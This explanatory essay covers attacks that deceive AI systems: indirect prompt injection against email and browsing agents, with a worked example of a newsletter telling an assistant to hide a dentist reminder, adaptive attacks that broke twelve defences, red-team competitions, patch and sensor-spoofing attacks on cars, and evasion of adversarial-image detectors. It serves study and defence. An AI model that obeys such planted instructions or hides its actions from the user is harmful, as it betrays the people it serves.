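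## Can language-model agents recognise text meant to deceive them?

A language-model agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to read web pages, send messages or edit files. It receives its instructions, and most of what it learns about its surroundings, as text. Anyone with an email account can put false text in front of such an agent, much as anyone with a suitable transmitter can broadcast a false AIS message. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text that the agent mistakes for an instruction. Situation awareness for the agent includes keeping track of who said what and with what authority.

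### A line in a newsletter

Suppose a user asks an assistant which of today's emails are urgent. The inbox holds a dentist's reminder about tomorrow's appointment, a question from a colleague and a shop's newsletter. The newsletter ends with a request that AI assistants mark the dentist's email as read and leave it out of any summary.

The assistant calls its email tool, which returns all three messages. The model then receives one sequence of text containing the developer's rules, the user's question and the emails. Labels show where each part begins, but the model has no separate input for commands, and any word in the sequence can affect what it does next. If it treats the newsletter's last line as information, it lists the dentist and the colleague. If it treats the line as an instruction, it marks the dentist's reminder as read and lists only the colleague, and the user, who sees nothing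 wrong with the answer, misses the appointment.

The model has read every word correctly, so the mistake is one of comprehension, Endsley's second level, as it is with a decoy. Checking the wording alone can't prevent this mistake, because "mark the dentist's email as read" has authority coming from the user but not from a shop. Ordinary emails also contain many requests, so a planted one doesn't have to look unusual.

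Researchers call a prompt injection indirect when the hostile text reaches the agent through a tool. In a direct injection, the user types the hostile text, usually to make the agent break its developer's rules.

### Three defences and their costs

Developers can use a form of adversarial training, in which they train the model on examples of injected text so that it learns to carry on with the user's task. MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3, was trained this way. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested it on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks involving email, calendars, travel and workplace chat. MetaSecAlign completed 73% of the tasks and the original Llama 57%, so the training did not visibly reduce performance there. Such training could still make a model ignore text it ought to follow, for instance when a user asks it to carry out the set-up steps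 in a document.

Another defence is a separate classifier that scans emails and web pages before the agent reads them and blocks suspicious ones. It is easy to add because the agent doesn't change, but it sometimes blocks harmless text. These false alarms can outnumber correct detections because hostile text is rare in most inboxes. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of the AgentDojo tasks on its own, but 39% when either of two classifiers, Protect AI or PIGuard, screened its input.

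A third approach accepts that the model may be fooled and keeps untrusted text from triggering actions. In a plan-then-execute design, such as CaMeL, the agent plans its actions from the user's request before it reads anything else. For the question about urgent emails, the plan would be to fetch the messages, pick out the urgent ones and list them. The plan has no step for marking messages as read, and the newsletter can't add one because the agent reads it only after the plan is set. The newsletter might still cause the model to leave the dentist's email off the list, because the model has to read the emails to judge which are urgent.

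Such an agent can't do tasks whose steps depend on what it finds, such as "do whatever my manager's email asks". Nasr and colleagues write that these designs suit a limited set of tasks and noticeably reduce usefulness.

A less restrictive design lets the agent choose its actions but checks the risky ones. Blockchain News describes OpenAI's Safe Url, which detects when an agent is about to send conversation data to a third party. The user sees what would be sent and must approve it, or the system blocks the action. Each request takes some of the user's attention, and people who see many may start approving them without reading.

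### Twelve defences against adaptive attacks

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 defences. The designers of most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. But researchers had usually tested such defences on fixed lists of known attacks, or with general-purpose attack programs not adapted to the defence.

PGD works poorly on text, because an attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount. Nasr and colleagues therefore used a search in which one language model writes candidate texts. The software plants each text in a simulated email or file, runs the defended agent and records what it does. A second model rates from 1 to 10 how close the attempt came to succeeding. The first model then receives a selection of earlier attempts with their ratings and writes new ones, for up to 800 queries. For some defences,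 the researchers instead used reinforcement learning, which also updates the attacking model based on how well its attempts work.

The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Spotlighting marks which text is trusted, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The fixed attack is a standard one from AgentDojo.

| Defence | Tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive search succeeds |
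|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% |
| PromptGuard (classifier) | 72% | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor (classifier) | 59% | 28% | 90% |
| Protect AI (classifier) | 39% | 15% | 90% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% |
| PIGuard (classifier) | 39% | 0% | 71% |

When the search succeeded against a defended agent, it typically needed only 14 to 46 queries. PIGuard was the most effective defence, but this may be partly because it blocked so much text that the agent could no longer do half of its usual work.

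MELON comes closest to checking whose instruction an agent is following. It runs the agent twice, and the second run replaces the user's request with a harmless request for a summary. If the agent makes the same tool calls in both runs, the text it read probably caused them. When the attacking model had information about how MELON worked, it soon found texts that took effect only in the first run, and its success rate against Llama 3.3 rose from 76% to 95%.

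Training on examples did little better. MetaSecAlign cut the fixed attack's success rate to 5%, from 35% against the original Llama, but the adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time against MetaSecAlign and 100% against the original. Another trained defence, StruQ, failed in every case tested. Nasr and colleagues compare these results to early adversarial training of image classifiers, which used fixed or weak attacks and failed against stronger ones. Training with PGD, which generates new attacks as the model learns, works better.

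The choice of model sometimes mattered more than the defence. The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, and the search succeeded against it 75% of the time with no defence and 47% with Spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger search would have broken it too, but did not run one.

They also held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours people, since hundreds could try each scenario and the search ran only once. But the best participant who tried all 29 also beat the search, succeeding in 75%.

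Nasr and colleagues did not test CaMeL and similar designs because the attack was bound to fail in most of their scenarios. This counts in favour of such designs, but it is inferred from how they work rather than from an attempt to break them.

### Two public competitions

Larger competitions have tested agents without added defences of this kind. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on one that ran for a month in spring 2025, with $171,800 in prizes. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules in 44 simulated settings, such as shopping, finance and healthcare. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed at least once on every kind of violation.

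Indirect attacks worked far more often than direct ones:

| Aim of the attack | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|
| Reveal confidential data | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Produce prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Take a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All attacks | 5.7% | 27.1% |

The organisers then chose 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. The attacks caused between 20% and 60% of the targeted violations with one attempt at each, depending on the model, and close to 100% with ten attempts on most models. These attacks had all worked on some model before, so untested attacks would succeed less often.

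Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe a follow-up with 13 models and about 272,000 attempts. This time, for an attack to succeed, the agent generally also had to hide what it had done from the user, as in the newsletter example. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates can't be compared directly with the previous year's 27.1%, because the scenarios were different, attacks generally had to stay hidden and the organisers counted every attempt. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for, advantages a real attacker often wouldn't have.

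In the follow-up, the number of successful attacks on each model kept rising roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, which gives some reason to doubt that attackers will run out of ideas. Attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, which suggests that models from different companies share weaknesses.

### Does more time to reason help?

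Many models can write out their reasoning before they act, which gives them a chance to notice that an instruction came from a newsletter rather than the user. Zou and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that such reasoning makes models more robust, but their own results were inconclusive. Reasoning helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly, while longer reasoning made almost no difference to OpenAI's o3-mini.

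Dziemian and colleagues found a modest benefit from reasoning when they tried 2,449 previously successful attacks on two versions of Kimi K2. The attacks worked 30% of the time on the version that reasons first and 35% on the version that doesn't. The true benefit may be larger, because some of the attacks were chosen for having beaten the reasoning version.

The competition run by Nasr and colleagues allows a comparison on five tasks. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash with no added defence.

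| Task | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace chat, first task | 9.3% | 4.7% |
| Workplace chat, second task | 28.8% | 10.7% |
| Email and calendar, first task | 2.7% | 5.0% |
| Email and calendar, second task | 4.4% | 5.3% |
| Travel | 2.9% | 12.8% |

Reasoning was associated with fewer successful attacks on the two chat tasks and more on the other three. Participants varied in skill and in how hard they tried, so some of these differences may not be due to reasoning. For GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini, raising the reasoning effort from low to medium changed the attack success rate by less than one percentage point on every undefended task.

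One likely reason for the mixed results is that many attacks give the model a false premise. A common one is that the hostile action is a necessary step in the user's task. A model that believes this can reason carefully and still conclude that it should comply, much as the officer on the *Helge Ingstad* reasoned logically from the belief that the tanker's lights were stationary.

Attackers can also plant text written to look like the model's own thoughts. In the follow-up competition, this was the most successful strategy, working in 4.3% of attempts. But most of the models had reasoning switched off, so it isn't clear how well this would work on a model with reasoning switched on.

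### Results from late 2026

Models have become much harder to fool over the past year. In November 2025, a single strong attack from a test by the security firm Gray Swan succeeded 4.7% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed 99% of the time, so some scenarios were probably much harder to attack than others.

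Results also depend on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reports that in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a computer through the screen with extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, at least one had succeeded 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with additional safeguards.

The figures from the second half of 2026 are far lower. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives the figures for Claude Opus 5, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives those for GPT-5.6, and Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026) gives those for GPT-6.

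| Model | Date | Test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | July | Web browsing, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | Gray Swan's test, 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | August | OpenAI's direct attacks | 0.05% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | August | OpenAI's indirect attacks | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Sol | October | OpenAI's direct attacks | 0.01% |
| GPT-6 Sol | October | OpenAI's indirect attacks | 2.87% |

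The tests differ too much to rank the two companies, and both released newer models in November. Indirect attacks worked much more often than direct ones in OpenAI's results, as they did in the 2025 competition.

Part of the improvement may come from better training. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker, trained through self-play, that the company uses to find and fix weaknesses in its models. Using such an attacker is closer to adversarial training with PGD than using a fixed list of examples, because the attacker can keep looking for new weaknesses. But OpenAI also used GPT-Red to generate the direct attacks on GPT-5.6. If the model was trained against the same attacker, its 0.05% result may not carry over to attackers that use different methods.

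Zero successful attacks in the 129 browsing scenarios are still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3% for attacks of the same kind, if each scenario counts as one independent trial. Other kinds of attack may succeed much more often. Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, describes a commissioned test of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, in which no attack succeeded in 72 scenarios run ten times each. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed a targeted attack that succeeded about 60% to 80% of the time, in a small sample. *FrontierBreach*, a test by the security company PromptArmor based on long office tasks, also reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider.

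According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams aimed at people. Dziemian and colleagues conclude from their results that developers should limit what an agent can do and keep untrusted text from influencing which actions it takes. An assistant with permission only to read emails could still leave the dentist out of its list, but it couldn't mark the reminder as read, so the user would still find it unread in the inbox.

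## Do attacks that work in the laboratory work in the field?

In most tests of attacks on image models, the attacker edits the exact pixels the model receives. An attacker on a road can usually change only an object, for example by sticking a printed patch on a stop sign. A passing car then photographs the patch from changing distances and angles and in varying light. Even if the patch fools the detector in some of those pictures, the rest of the car's software may correct the mistake before it affects the driving.

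### Three attacks on four production cars

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran the first large test of such attacks on cars that people can buy. They borrowed or rented four recent models from popular US brands. Two recognise stop signs and three recognise speed-limit signs (one does both), which gives five combinations of car and sign.

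The attacks were RP₂, SIB and FTE, three published methods of designing a patch that makes a detector miss a sign. Wang and colleagues couldn't inspect the cars' software, so they designed each patch against one of two public detectors and relied on it also working on the cars. They ran each of the 30 combinations three times on an empty rooftop car park on sunny afternoons, with the cars approaching the sign at 5 mph from about 50 metres away. An attack succeeded if the car didn't display the sign when the driver needed it.

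| Attack | Success on other research models, from the original papers | Stop sign, car 1 | Stop sign, car 2 | Speed limit, cars 2, 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 18.9% | 0 of 6 runs | 3 of 6 | 0 of 18 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 18 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 18 |

Only 6 of the 90 runs (6.7%) succeeded, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. The results in those papers also poorly predicted which attack would work. FTE, which had transferred best between research models, failed on every car, while RP₂, which had transferred worst, was one of the two attacks that succeeded.

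The average success rate is low, but one RP₂ patch and one SIB patch hid the stop sign from car 2 in all three runs. An attacker with a car of that model could find them by trying six patches. The other 28 combinations of car and patch failed every time. Three failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to 63%, so a few of these combinations might sometimes work, but 84 failures out of 84 make it unlikely that many do.

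### Why a car's memory makes signs hard to hide

Part of the explanation may be that cars store the signs they detect. Wang and colleagues showed each stationary car a sign for one to three seconds, removed it, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. The researchers call this spatial memorization, meaning that the car stores a sign's type and position until it has passed that position. Ordinary object tracking typically drops an object within three seconds of losing sight of it. Longer storage suits traffic signs because a new speed limit applies only from the sign onwards.

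A car with this kind of memory needs to recognise a sign only once. To hide a real sign, an attacker has to succeed at every moment of the approach, but a false sign has to fool the car at only one moment. If the attack succeeds with probabilities f₁, f₂, …, fₘ at m independent moments, then

chance of hiding a sign throughout = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

chance that a false sign appears = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)…(1 − fₘ).

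| Independent moments | Hiding attack, 90% success at each | False sign, 10% success at each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% |
| 4 | 66% | 34% |
| 20 | 12% | 88% |

The number of moments, m, depends on the car's speed. If a car can recognise a sign from a distance d, drives at speed v and must see it for a time t to store it, then m = d/(v·t). The cars in the test needed at most one second to store a sign. At 5 mph, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, so a hiding attack had to work at 22 or more moments. At 30 mph, covering the same distance takes less than four seconds. The car-park test was therefore harder for a hiding attack than ordinary driving would be, and success rates on a real street could be higher than 6.7%.

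The moments in a real approach aren't independent, because the patch, the camera and the light stay much the same throughout. In the extreme case, a patch that works at one moment works at all of them. The hiding attack would then succeed 90% of the time and the false sign 10% of the time, however long the approach. Real success rates should fall between these figures and those in the table.

Memory can't fully explain the failed attacks either. The one car without memory resisted all six stop-sign patches, and both successful patches worked on a car with memory. Wang and colleagues could not examine the cars' software to find out what else differed.

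They also calculated how memory would affect attacks by someone with full knowledge of the detector. They printed the patches, measured outdoors how often each one hid a stop sign over the last 30 metres, and applied the formula for a range of speeds and memory times.

| Attack | Pictures in which the patch hides the sign | Calculated chance of hiding it throughout |
|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 56.8% | 6.6% |
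| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

RP₂ hid the sign almost perfectly from more than 20 metres away, but in only 10% of pictures taken between 5 and 10 metres, where a car that remembers signs would detect it. The method behind SIB can also produce false signs. In individual pictures, its hiding attack was about three times as effective as its false signs, but when the car's memory was included, the false signs were more effective, with an 87.6% chance of success.

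### False signs and false stops

A later test on real cars supports the finding that false signs are the easier attack. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), researchers drove cars with commercial sign-recognition systems past false signs ten times in each scenario. The cars displayed a 5 km/h speed limit or a warning about children crossing, as the attackers intended, in 97% of passes overall. The researchers moved the car away between passes to clear its memory. The cars and the method of attack differed from those in the earlier test, so memory doesn't account for the whole gap between 97% and 6.7%. A driver who sees a 5 km/h limit on a main road will probably ignore it.

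Making a car act on a false sign is harder than making it report one. In *Dynamic Deception* (2026), a pedestrian displayed a patch designed to pass for a stop sign. The patch succeeded 33% of the time on a substitute model. The driving system under attack also reported stop signs that weren't there, but the car never stopped for one.

Hiding attacks can fail at the same stage. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites research in which attacks that made a detector miss its target more than 70% of the time could still have no effect on a complete driving system. It also cites an attack that worked, in which patches on the road made automated lane-centring systems leave their lane before a driver could react. Lane centring may be more vulnerable because it steers continuously by the markings it detects, so even a brief error can move the car.

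### Which errors reach the brakes and steering

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, examined this question for 34 types of attack on the sensors of cars, ground robots and drones. They reviewed 121 papers and drew a graph for each attack, showing how an error could pass from the sensor through detection, tracking, prediction and planning to the vehicle's movement. Each link in a graph has conditions, such as how precisely the attacker can control the error and whether it lasts from one picture to the next. Some of the routes are:

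| Attack | Main conditions | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Patch on a traffic sign | The error persists, and the car has no map that lists the sign | The car breaks a traffic rule |
| Patch that disrupts lane detection | The error persists | The car leaves the road |
| False object in LiDAR data | LiDAR outweighs the other sensors, and the object seems close | The car brakes |
| Real object removed from LiDAR data | LiDAR outweighs the other sensors, and the removal works almost every time | Collision |
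| Object shaped to evade both camera and LiDAR | Both sensors keep missing it | Collision |
| GPS spoofing | GPS outweighs the other sensors, and the error is large and persistent | The car takes a wrong route or leaves the road |
| Sound that disturbs a motion sensor | The motion sensor outweighs the others, and the surroundings are unfavourable | Collision |

Two experts drew each graph independently and then settled their differences. The graphs therefore show which routes the experts judged plausible, but not how likely an attack is to succeed.

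An attacker who wants a car to brake for a vehicle that doesn't exist could put a false one just in front of the car, but current equipment has trouble creating false LiDAR objects within about five metres of a modern sensor. Zhang and colleagues consider it more feasible to create one further away, in the next lane, and make it drift sideways over several scans. The tracking software then treats it as a moving vehicle, the prediction software forecasts that it will cut in, and the planner brakes to avoid a collision. However, the attacker has to keep the false object moving consistently.

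Tracking makes false objects easier to maintain and real ones harder to hide, much as the memory for traffic signs does. It fills short gaps in detection, so the system can keep following a false vehicle through a few scans in which the attack fails, or a real vehicle through a few scans in which the attack hides it. Attacks on prediction also have to last, and in one study in the review, sustaining an error over six consecutive frames was much harder than causing it in one.

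The biggest gap in this research is the lack of tests with sensor fusion. Researchers tested only 4 of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation with fusion in place, although a second sensor may undo an attack on the first. Khan and Hasan included fusion in their simulated camera-LiDAR attack, but they stopped at a false detection and didn't test whether a car would brake. For most of the other attacks, the published success rate applies to a single sensor and is only a rough guide to the danger on a road.

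The review also leaves out end-to-end driving systems, in which one network turns sensor data directly into driving commands. These may have no separate tracker or planner to correct an error, so the conclusions about tracking and prediction may not apply to them.

### Decoy drones in Ukraine

Decoys avoid many of these difficulties because they don't depend on the details of a particular model. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) describes two that Russia has sent with its attack drones since 2024, the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya. Each carries a Luneburg lens, which reflects radar waves back towards their source, so the small, cheap aircraft returns an echo close to that of an armed Shahed or Geran drone.

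Maurin, citing media reports, says 50% of the drones in Russian swarms are decoys, but the linked Ukrinform story gives a figure of about 40%. If defenders can't tell decoys from armed drones and fire one interceptor at each, a 50% share of decoys doubles the cost of stopping each armed drone, and a 40% share raises it by two-thirds.

The decoys cost less than $10,000 each, while a Western surface-to-air interceptor costs from several hundred thousand to several million dollars. A defender who fires a $500,000 missile at a decoy therefore spends at least 50 times as much as the attacker. Ukraine has developed cheaper interceptors in response, including the $2,500 Sting drone. Four Stings cost as much as one $10,000 decoy.

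Cheap interceptors also make it less important to recognise a decoy. If an armed drone that gets through would do $1 million of damage, firing is worthwhile when the chance that the drone is armed, multiplied by $1 million, exceeds the cost of the interceptor. That chance must be above 50% for a $500,000 missile but only above 0.25% for a Sting, so a defender with Stings can afford to fire at almost everything while supplies last. Decoys still use up interceptors and their operators' time.

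There is much less evidence that decoys fool automated classifiers. Maurin, who fought at Pokrovsk and later founded a decoy development company, gives an example of deceiving people. In January 2025, Ukrainian troops didn't know whether their side still held a trench. The Russians were listening to the radio, so Maurin pretended to call for help from inside the trench. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed three people leaving a bunker to check the trench, which revealed that Russian soldiers held it.

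Maurin argues that armies should aim such tricks at automated systems too, but calls the effect on classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result". A new decoy might fool a classifier at first, then stop working once engineers add confirmed examples to the training data. It might still take up computing time or an analyst's attention before the system rejects it. Maurin presents both effects as hypotheses, and a company that sells decoys would benefit if they were true. The claim that decoys use up interceptors is better supported.

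### SABER's tests of military vehicles

DARPA, the US military's research agency, has a programme to test how well attacks on AI work under battlefield conditions. DARPA's *SABER* states that such attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings" and that the security risks therefore "remain largely unknown". The agency is assembling a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack autonomous vehicles that could enter service within one to three years.

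DARPA's call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), explains why laboratory results may mislead. Researchers have usually assumed that the attacker controls the model's input perfectly and has a copy of its parameters, but a real enemy would have to obtain that access first. A patch lying in a field also has to work despite glare, bad weather and a camera that approaches from an unexpected angle. DARPA therefore treats published success rates as an upper limit that attacks may not reach in practice.

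That is reasonable for a single patch, but an enemy could use several methods together. In DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), the programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, says that researchers haven't fully explored how an adversary could combine attacks to cause real harm. Testing one attack at a time would not show how one could make another more effective. For instance, jamming GPS could make a vehicle depend more on its cameras, so a patch that would normally have little effect could send it the wrong way.

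SABER has two exercises, each with four week-long experiments:

| | Ground vehicle | Rotary-wing drone |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Drive to a goal | Complete a mission, such as reconnaissance or a strike |
| Likely sensors | Ordinary and thermal cameras, GPS, LiDAR, radar | Ordinary and thermal cameras |
| Red team's aim | Reduce the average speed | Reduce the share of successful missions |
| Planned months of the programme | 5 to 13 | 14 to 22 |

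The red team receives no passwords or model parameters in advance. It may place objects in the vehicle's path, interfere with sensors, break into the computers that run the AI or corrupt the data used to retrain it. Taking over the steering directly doesn't count, because that would be an ordinary cyberattack. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) adds that the experiments will vary how much the red team knows about its target. This could show how much an attack's success in the laboratory depends on white-box access.

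DARPA scores the red team with the formula

effectiveness = 1 / (θ_P·P + θ_T·T + θ_C·C).

P is the vehicle's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and the weights θ add up to 1. Suppose an attack halves a vehicle's speed, so that P = 0.5, with T = 0.4, C = 0.3 and equal weights. The denominator is 0.4, so the score is 2.5.

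The target is a score 40% above the first experiment's by the end of each exercise, here 3.5. The red team could reach that by cutting T and C to about 0.18 each, without slowing the vehicle any further. A rising score could therefore mean that attacks are doing more damage or only that they are cheaper and faster, so anyone judging the risk to the vehicles would need P separately.

The programme started later than planned. DARPA had expected to begin in November 2025, but Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports a $3.9 million contract for BAE Systems in February 2026. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. If the 24-month programme began in February, the ground-vehicle exercise started in June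 2026 and will run until February 2027, and the drone tests will follow.

DARPA does not appear to have published any results by early December 2026. We can infer little from this about how the tests have gone, because attending the exercises requires a secret-level security clearance and DARPA must approve any publication.

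## How is robustness to deception measured?

Until programmes such as SABER publish field results, most claims about robustness rest on laboratory tests. These can make the same detector look sound or useless, depending on what the researchers measured. Five measures are common, and each leaves something out:

| Measure | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC under attack | How well the anomaly score ranks altered anomalies above normal inputs | How many anomalies the detector catches at a usable threshold |
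| Detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate | How many attacks a working detector would catch | Whether the missed attacks did any harm |
| Share of inputs both misread and undetected | How often an attack fools the system without raising an alarm | Stronger attacks that nobody tried |
| Certified bound | A level that results can't fall below under any attack within the budget | Attacks outside the budget |
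| Cost to the attacker | How much change, time or money a successful attack takes | Whether a real attacker would pay it |

### Two detectors with the same AUROC

Suppose a factory tests two detectors on cracked parts whose images an attacker has altered. Detector A gives every cracked part a score of 5. It gives 90% of sound parts a 1 and the other 10%, which have glare on them, a 9. A cracked part outranks a sound one in 90% of pairs, so the AUROC is 90%. Detector B scores 80% of the cracked parts above every sound part, but ranks the other 20% against sound parts no better than chance. Its AUROC is 80% + ½ × 20%, which is also 90%.

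| | AUROC | Caught at a 10% false-positive rate | Caught at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Detector B | 90% | 82% | 80% |

To keep false alarms to 1%, the factory must set detector A's threshold at 9 or higher, and the detector then misses every cracked part.

Tests by Gursoy and Mansard show a similar gap. Their detector, TriScore, tries to distinguish attacked photographs from unaltered ones by combining three signals from one image classifier: the energy score, the image's closeness to a boundary between classes, and the stability of the prediction when the image is mirrored or cropped. Averaged over ten attacks on a network called RegNet, TriScore's AUROC was 72%, the best of 16 detectors. At a 5% false-positive rate, it caught only 10.5% of the attacked images, while random alarms would have caught 5%. The energy score alone had a slightly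 lower AUROC, about 70%, but caught 16.9% at the same false-positive rate. Someone choosing between the two by AUROC would therefore pick the one that catches fewer attacks at that rate.

### How two researchers bypassed ten detectors

A detection rate also depends on what the attacker knew. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, took ten methods for detecting adversarial images from seven recent papers and bypassed all of them. They tested each method against three attackers:

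1. One attacker doesn't know the detector exists and attacks only the classifier.
2. Another knows everything about the detector, including its parameters, and attacks it together with the classifier.
3. The last knows how the engineers trained the detector but has no copy of it. This attacker trains a substitute, attacks that and hopes the result transfers.

Testing in this order saves work because a detector that fails against the unaware attacker needs no further tests, and one that withstands the fully informed attacker will also withstand the partly informed one.

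One of the ten methods gave the classifier an extra class for adversarial images. On handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of attacks by someone unaware of it. When Carlini and Wagner designed attacks against the defended network, they succeeded every time, and the average size of the change to the image rose only about 10%, from 2.05 to 2.26. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, the method was weak even against the unaware attacker, since catching 70% of attacks meant flagging 40% of normal images.

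A second method used a separate network as the detector, so the attacker had to fool two networks at once. Carlini and Wagner combined them into one classifier with an extra class, whose logit was

(D + 1) × (the highest ordinary logit),

where D is the detector's output, which is positive when it considers the image adversarial. Suppose the highest ordinary logit is 8, for the digit 3. If D = 0.5, the extra class gets 12 and wins. If D = −0.5, it gets 4 and the answer is 3. Any attack that makes the combined classifier answer "3" has therefore fooled both networks, and a standard attack on it succeeded every time.

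Carlini and Wagner found that the most obvious objective for an attack often made a defence look much more robust than it was. With well-chosen objectives, five of the ten defences they tested added no robustness against an informed attacker, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data such as digits.

### Choosing how much to evade

When a classifier has a detector, an adaptive attacker tries to make the classifier misread an image and to keep the detector from flagging it. The two success rates, measured separately, don't determine how often an attack does both. If an attack makes the classifier misread 60% of images and gets 60% past the detector, it could do both for anywhere from 20% to 60% of images. Gursoy and Mansard therefore counted the images that TriScore's classifier misread and that TriScore also failed to flag, at a 5% false-positive rate.

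Their attacker knew the whole system and ran 40 steps of PGD with ε = 4/255. Each step followed the signs of

g/‖g‖ − λ · h/‖h‖,

where g is the gradient of the classifier's loss, h is the gradient of the anomaly score, and λ, as in Borji's attack, is the weight on evasion. Dividing each gradient by its length stops the larger one from dominating.

For example, suppose an image has three pixels, with g = (2, 2, 1) and h = (1, −2, 2), both of length 3. The table shows the effect of moving each pixel by one level.

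| λ | Direction of each pixel | Change in the classifier's loss | Change in the anomaly score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +, +, + | +5 | +1 |
| 1 | +, +, − | +3 | −3 |
| 4 | −, +, − | −1 | −5 |

The attack both fools the classifier and evades the detector only at the middle setting of λ. At λ = 0, it fools the classifier but makes the image look slightly more anomalous, and at λ = 4, it evades the detector but makes the classifier more accurate.

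The same pattern appeared on real images. For each of four classifiers, the table shows the share of 2,000 photographs that it misclassified and TriScore did not flag.

| Classifier | λ = 0 (ignores the detector) | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-T | 16.3% | 98.9% | 99.3% | 97.4% | 31.0% | 21.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | 33.2% | 82.4% | 86.5% | 80.6% | 24.7% | 20.2% |
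| RegNet | 44.7% | 97.2% | 97.1% | 87.4% | 17.6% | 14.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 77.0% | 96.0% | 95.3% | 70.7% | 26.2% | 24.2% |

Swin-T looked safest when the attacker ignored the detector, but was the easiest to attack when the attacker targeted both the classifier and the detector. An evaluator has to try a range of λ values and report the worst result. Someone who tried only λ = 2 on RegNet would have reported 17.6%, less than the 44.7% for an attacker who didn't know about TriScore, and might have concluded that the detector withstands adaptive attacks. The best λ for the attacker also differed between classifiers, so an evaluator can't reuse the value from an earlier test.

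Each figure includes errors that the attack did not cause. The four classifiers misclassified 15% to 24% of the photographs before they were altered, which accounts for almost everything in the last column. Among the photographs each classifier originally got right, the attack succeeded 85% to 99% of the time at its best λ. The true worst case may be higher, because Gursoy and Mansard ran the attack only once per image, without restarting it from different points.

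The images that evaded TriScore also evaded five other detectors, including those based on the softmax and energy scores, at least 99% of the time, although the attack did not target those detectors. TriScore's three signals all come from the same classifier, so an attacker who controls the classifier's response can influence all three.

### What a standard attack suite can establish

Writing a new attack for every defence takes skill, and some teams may do it better than others, so a standard suite of attacks makes results easier to compare. The best-known suite for images is AutoAttack, which combines three white-box attacks and one black-box attack (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026, *USAD*). Other types of data need different suites; *TabularBench*, for example, tests models of tabular data with a mixture of gradient and search attacks.

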